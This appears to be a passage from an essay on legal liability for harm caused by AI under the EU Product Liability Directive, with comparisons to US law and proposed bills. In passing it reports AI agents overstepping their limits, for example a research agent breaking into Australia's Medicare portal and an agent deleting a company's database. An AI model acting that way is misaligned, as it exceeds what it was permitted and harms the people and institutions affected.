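The patient's lawyers need the update history, the test results and the logs for that night, and the firms hold all of them. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. It can also order the defendant to compile and organise it so that an outsider can follow it. Judges must keep such orders proportionate and can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

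Under the Directive, a product is presumed defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence it is required to disclose. A manufacturer that said it couldn't find a file like Tesla's crash data would therefore risk losing on the question of defect. The other presumptions help claimants who have the records but can't interpret them.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
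| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm | Defect |
| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two she has shown to be likely |

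The patient could probably win without explaining the model, because ten tablets instead of one is an obvious malfunction and her injuries are typical of an overdose. Her case would be harder if the model had combined two prescriptions in a way that only a specialist would question. The last presumption is meant for cases like that. She would have to show that a defect was likely, but not how the AI worked or why its workings made proof difficult.

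Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. The EU says in the preamble that it wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, which Britain also decided against for bankers. How much the last presumption helps will depend on what judges consider "excessive". Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording. That may conflict with the Directive, which generally forbids governments to adopt stricter or more lenient rules than its own.

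Disclosure is also limited, because a firm can disclose only what it has and the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by firms that aren't defendants. If the patient sues only the Irish firm, the firm may truthfully reply that the developer holds the logs. She should therefore sue the developer as well, even though the Irish firm could pay.

Some companies may respond by writing less down. Reed Smith warns its clients that courts in many EU countries can demand messages to and from a company's in-house lawyers. The Robodebt officials had a similar reason to keep awkward advice off the record. A duty to keep logs would help preserve a record of what the machine did, but not of what its makers discussed.

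### The whole loss from any one firm

The three firms are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can sue the pharmacy chain in her own town for the full €1 million and leave the chain to pursue the others.

The three firms would owe the patient just as much if a nurse had visited that morning and failed to notice the ten tablets, because mistakes by outsiders don't reduce the firms' liability to her. This removes much of the financial reason for putting a person in the moral crumple zone. The same rule applies when a hacker exploits a weakness that made the product defective.

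In the Florida case, the jury held Tesla responsible for 33% of a $129 million loss and the driver for the rest. Under the Directive, the driver's mistake would not have reduced the claims of the people he hit, so a manufacturer liable for a defect would have owed them the full $129 million. It could still have owed less in total than Tesla did, because the Directive gives no right to punitive damages.

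A court can reduce the award if the injured person was herself at fault, for example because she didn't install a safety update. The firms may therefore blame the patient for swallowing ten tablets. But the machine is made for people who lose track of their medicine, so a judge who takes seriously what the preamble says about inattentive users should be slow to accept that argument.

### Whether the developer takes care

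Compensating the patient doesn't guarantee that the developer will be more careful next time. Suppose the developer could have run a €9,000 test before each update, which would have cut the chance of a €1 million loss from 5% to 3%. The test prevents €20,000 in losses on average, more than it costs, so somebody should pay for it.

| How the firms bear the loss | Developer's share | What the test saves the developer | Does it run the test? |
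|---|---|---|---|
| The developer bears everything | €1,000,000 | €20,000 | Yes |
| Each firm owes the patient only a third | €333,333 | €6,667 | No |
| Joint and several liability, equal contributions, all solvent | €333,333 | €6,667 | No |
| Joint and several liability, equal contributions, pharmacy chain insolvent | €500,000 | €10,000 | Yes |

Joint and several liability affects the developer's incentive only when one of the three firms can't pay. If the pharmacy chain is insolvent and each firm owes only its own third, the patient loses €333,333. Under joint and several liability, she recovers the full amount, and the other two firms pay half each.

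With these figures, though, the developer runs the test only if it thinks beforehand that there is at least a 70% chance the chain won't be able to pay. A developer whose customers are large and financially sound will skip it.

Dividing the loss by fault would work better than dividing it equally. The developer runs the test whenever it expects to bear at least 45% of the loss, because 45% of €20,000 is €9,000. If a court gave the largest share to the firm that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, the developer's share would often exceed 45%. The Directive leaves these contributions to national law, so courts in Dublin and Paris may divide the same loss differently.

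Making the developer bear all the liability would give the other firms less reason to take care. The Irish firm could have programmed the machine never to release more than three tablets at once, which might have cost less than any test of the model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no single party has all the relevant information, because developers know their models' weaknesses and users know what they will do with the models. They conclude that the law shouldn't put the whole regulatory burden on one party.

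Microsoft funds the project and would benefit from that conclusion, but the argument is sound. However, it is about regulation, where an agency can give each firm a different task. An injured patient needs someone to pay her first, and the firms can argue about their contributions afterwards.

### How contracts move the cost

No contract can limit or exclude a firm's liability to the injured person under the Directive, and national law can't cap it either. The patient's claim would be the same even if she had ticked a box accepting all risks.

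The firms can still bargain over who ultimately bears the cost. Reed Smith advises its clients to review the terms in their contracts on indemnities (promises to cover another firm's losses) and contributions. These terms can undo the incentive that the liability rule creates.

Suppose the developer's contract caps what it can owe the Irish firm at a year's fees (€50,000) and makes the Irish firm reimburse anything beyond that amount that a patient wins from the developer. If we leave out the pharmacy chain, the €9,000 test now saves the Irish firm €19,000 but the developer only €1,000, because the developer can never lose more than €50,000.

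In theory the Irish firm should offer to pay for the test, but it may not know that an update is coming or that such a test exists. Reed and colleagues point out that firms in the chain often keep what they know about risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A small customer may also be unable to change a large developer's standard terms. The contract then leaves the cost with a firm that can do little about the danger.

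An indemnity protects the developer only if the company that gave it can pay. If the Irish firm goes bankrupt, the developer has to pay the patient itself. A developer that shifts liability to thinly funded start-ups may therefore have less protection than it expects.

The Directive allows one such deal, in which a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product agrees not to claim a contribution from that firm if the software is defective. The patient can still sue the small firm directly. The EU wanted to protect small software makers, and the manufacturer of the complete product is liable anyway.

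### Harms the Directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Property used only for work is excluded. Data used even partly for work is also excluded, because the EU feared too many lawsuits. If a faulty AI agent ruined a laptop that a freelance designer used for both work and personal purposes, she could claim for the laptop and her family photographs, but not for her invoices.

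The Directive doesn't impose liability for pure financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone, so most of the victims described earlier would have had no claim under it, even if it had applied to their cases.

| Harm | Would the Directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine Herzberg's death in Tempe | Probably | It covers death, and a firm that builds a product for its own use can be a manufacturer |
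| PocketOS's deleted database | No | The victim was a company |
| The breach of Australia's Medicare portal | No | The victim was a government agency |
| The 55-year-old applicant who got no interview | No | Discrimination alone is not enough |
| Money taken for false Robodebt debts | No | The loss was purely financial |

These victims may have other claims. The applicant can sue for discrimination, as plaintiffs did in the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, and EU data protection law has its own right to compensation. But she wouldn't have the Directive's presumptions to help with proof, which was her main problem.

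The gap for financial losses will matter more as AI agents handle money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan's terms leave customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent. The Directive's ban on such terms doesn't help these customers, because it protects only people who have suffered the kinds of damage the Directive lists.

Time limits could also bar some claims. A victim has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the firm responsible. Her right to claim normally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

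### Late laws and a withdrawn proposal

A person generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until it becomes national law. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted three EU countries that had finished this process (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve that had draft laws. Seven had taken only early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress.

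In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), a software developer in Austria, reports that Germany published its law on 27 October but that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. A French patient's rights may therefore depend for a while on how quickly France acts.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including harm that agents cause during testing, before anyone sells them. By late October, members of the Parliament were divided over whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member who responded to worries about innovation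 by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative.

The EU's AI Act, which regulates firms that supply or use AI systems, is also behind schedule. Its enforcement and transparency rules began on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). But the EU has postponed the main duties for one large group of high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The duties for other high-risk systems will start in August 2028.

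This delay probably affects lawsuits too. Courts presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule, including any requirement to keep logs. Until the AI Act's duties on risk management and human oversight apply, claimants will have fewer such rules to cite.

### Chatbots and search summaries

Other courts have used older law to deal with some of the harms the Directive leaves out. Air Canada refused to honour a discount its chatbot had promised a passenger, and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for what its chatbot said (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). The airline was using an agency strategy, with software in the role of the contractor. California's AB 316 targets a similar defence, that an AI system acted autonomously.

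In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the summaries its AI writes above search results. Google had argued that users could check the summaries themselves and knew not to trust AI blindly. Leaving the checking to users is a policy strategy in Hood's sense. The court rejected it and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

These rulings fit Schneier's view that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. They are easier cases than the pill dispenser because each company was speaking to the public through its own service. Neither ruling settles how an airline and the firm that trained its chatbot should divide liability. Google had no outside developer to blame because its own model wrote the summaries.

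### American hacking law and two bills

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But American law doesn't clearly make them liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on whether the developer or the user should pay, or on how careful a developer has to be.

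The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent. If someone orders an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the order is good evidence of that intent. But OpenAI's agent had been told to research medical spending when it broke into the Medicare portal. A prosecutor with similar facts would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in, and no court can convict the agent.

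Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warns that an AI agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody liable. This may be slightly overstated, since a victim can sue for negligence without proving intent. But the victim would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and courts have hardly begun to decide that.

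Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers of AI agents liable for hacking, under criminal and civil law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Stanciuc, a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its model's hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

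Neither proposal is law, but the difference between them would matter in a case like the Medicare breach. Under the senators' bill, lawyers would argue over whether it was reasonable to run a research agent without the usual safeguards. OpenAI could cite industry practice and the need to study what its models can do. Under Trahan's draft, that argument wouldn't protect it from having to pay.

### The case against strict liability

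Strict liability has long been justified for dangerous activities. For example, someone who keeps a tiger must pay if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing interest in applying strict liability to AI, but warns that it might not work, and that it might curtail open-source models and push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

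The most common complaint is that developers would pay for harm they couldn't predict, because a model has thousands of uses and its developer may never hear of most of them. The Directive partly addresses this by requiring a defect, so a developer isn't liable merely because its model was somewhere in the chain. A developer can also avoid liability if the integrator's design caused the defect. The complaint would be stronger against a rule that made developers pay for all harm.

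Once a developer has released an open model for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies or see who has removed the safeguards. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product becomes liable for its defects. The volunteers who wrote OpenClaw would therefore probably not be liable, while a firm selling a household assistant based on it would be.

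The exemption's scope is unclear because many companies release open models for business reasons. Januschewsky suspects that a free tool on a company's website falls outside the exemption. Software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial.

The exemption may also leave victims with nobody who can pay them, for example when a criminal or a careless student downloads an exempt model and hurts someone with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has warned of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from open models. His company competes with them, but the worry isn't absurd. Still, making volunteers strictly liable seems a poor answer, because most couldn't pay and many would stop publishing.

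Small firms worry that one judgment could ruin them. Insurance and agreements with larger manufacturers can help, and if a firm can't afford to insure its product, that is some evidence that the product is dangerous. But an insurer that knows little about AI may charge a careful start-up as much as a reckless one. Large developers would then gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

Liability might give AI developers another reason to compete with their customers. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by its customers' products may decide to build those products itself, so that it can control the risk and keep the profit. It would have less reason to do this if customers contributed to the damages, because it wouldn't have to pay for all of their mistakes. Developers may well have better reasons to enter their customers' markets, so liability would be at most one cause among several.

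Bankruptcy is the hardest problem for supporters of strict liability. A developer with only €200,000 to lose saves at most €4,000 by running the €9,000 test, so it skips the test even if the law makes it liable for the full €1 million. A very large company has the same weak incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost many times what it owns. Compulsory insurance would help with the small firm, and with the large one up to the limit an insurer would accept. Beyond that limit, liability can't replace safety rules that apply before anyone is hurt. The Directive doesn't require firms to insure, but it requires the European Commission to report by December 2030 on whether firms can get insurance.
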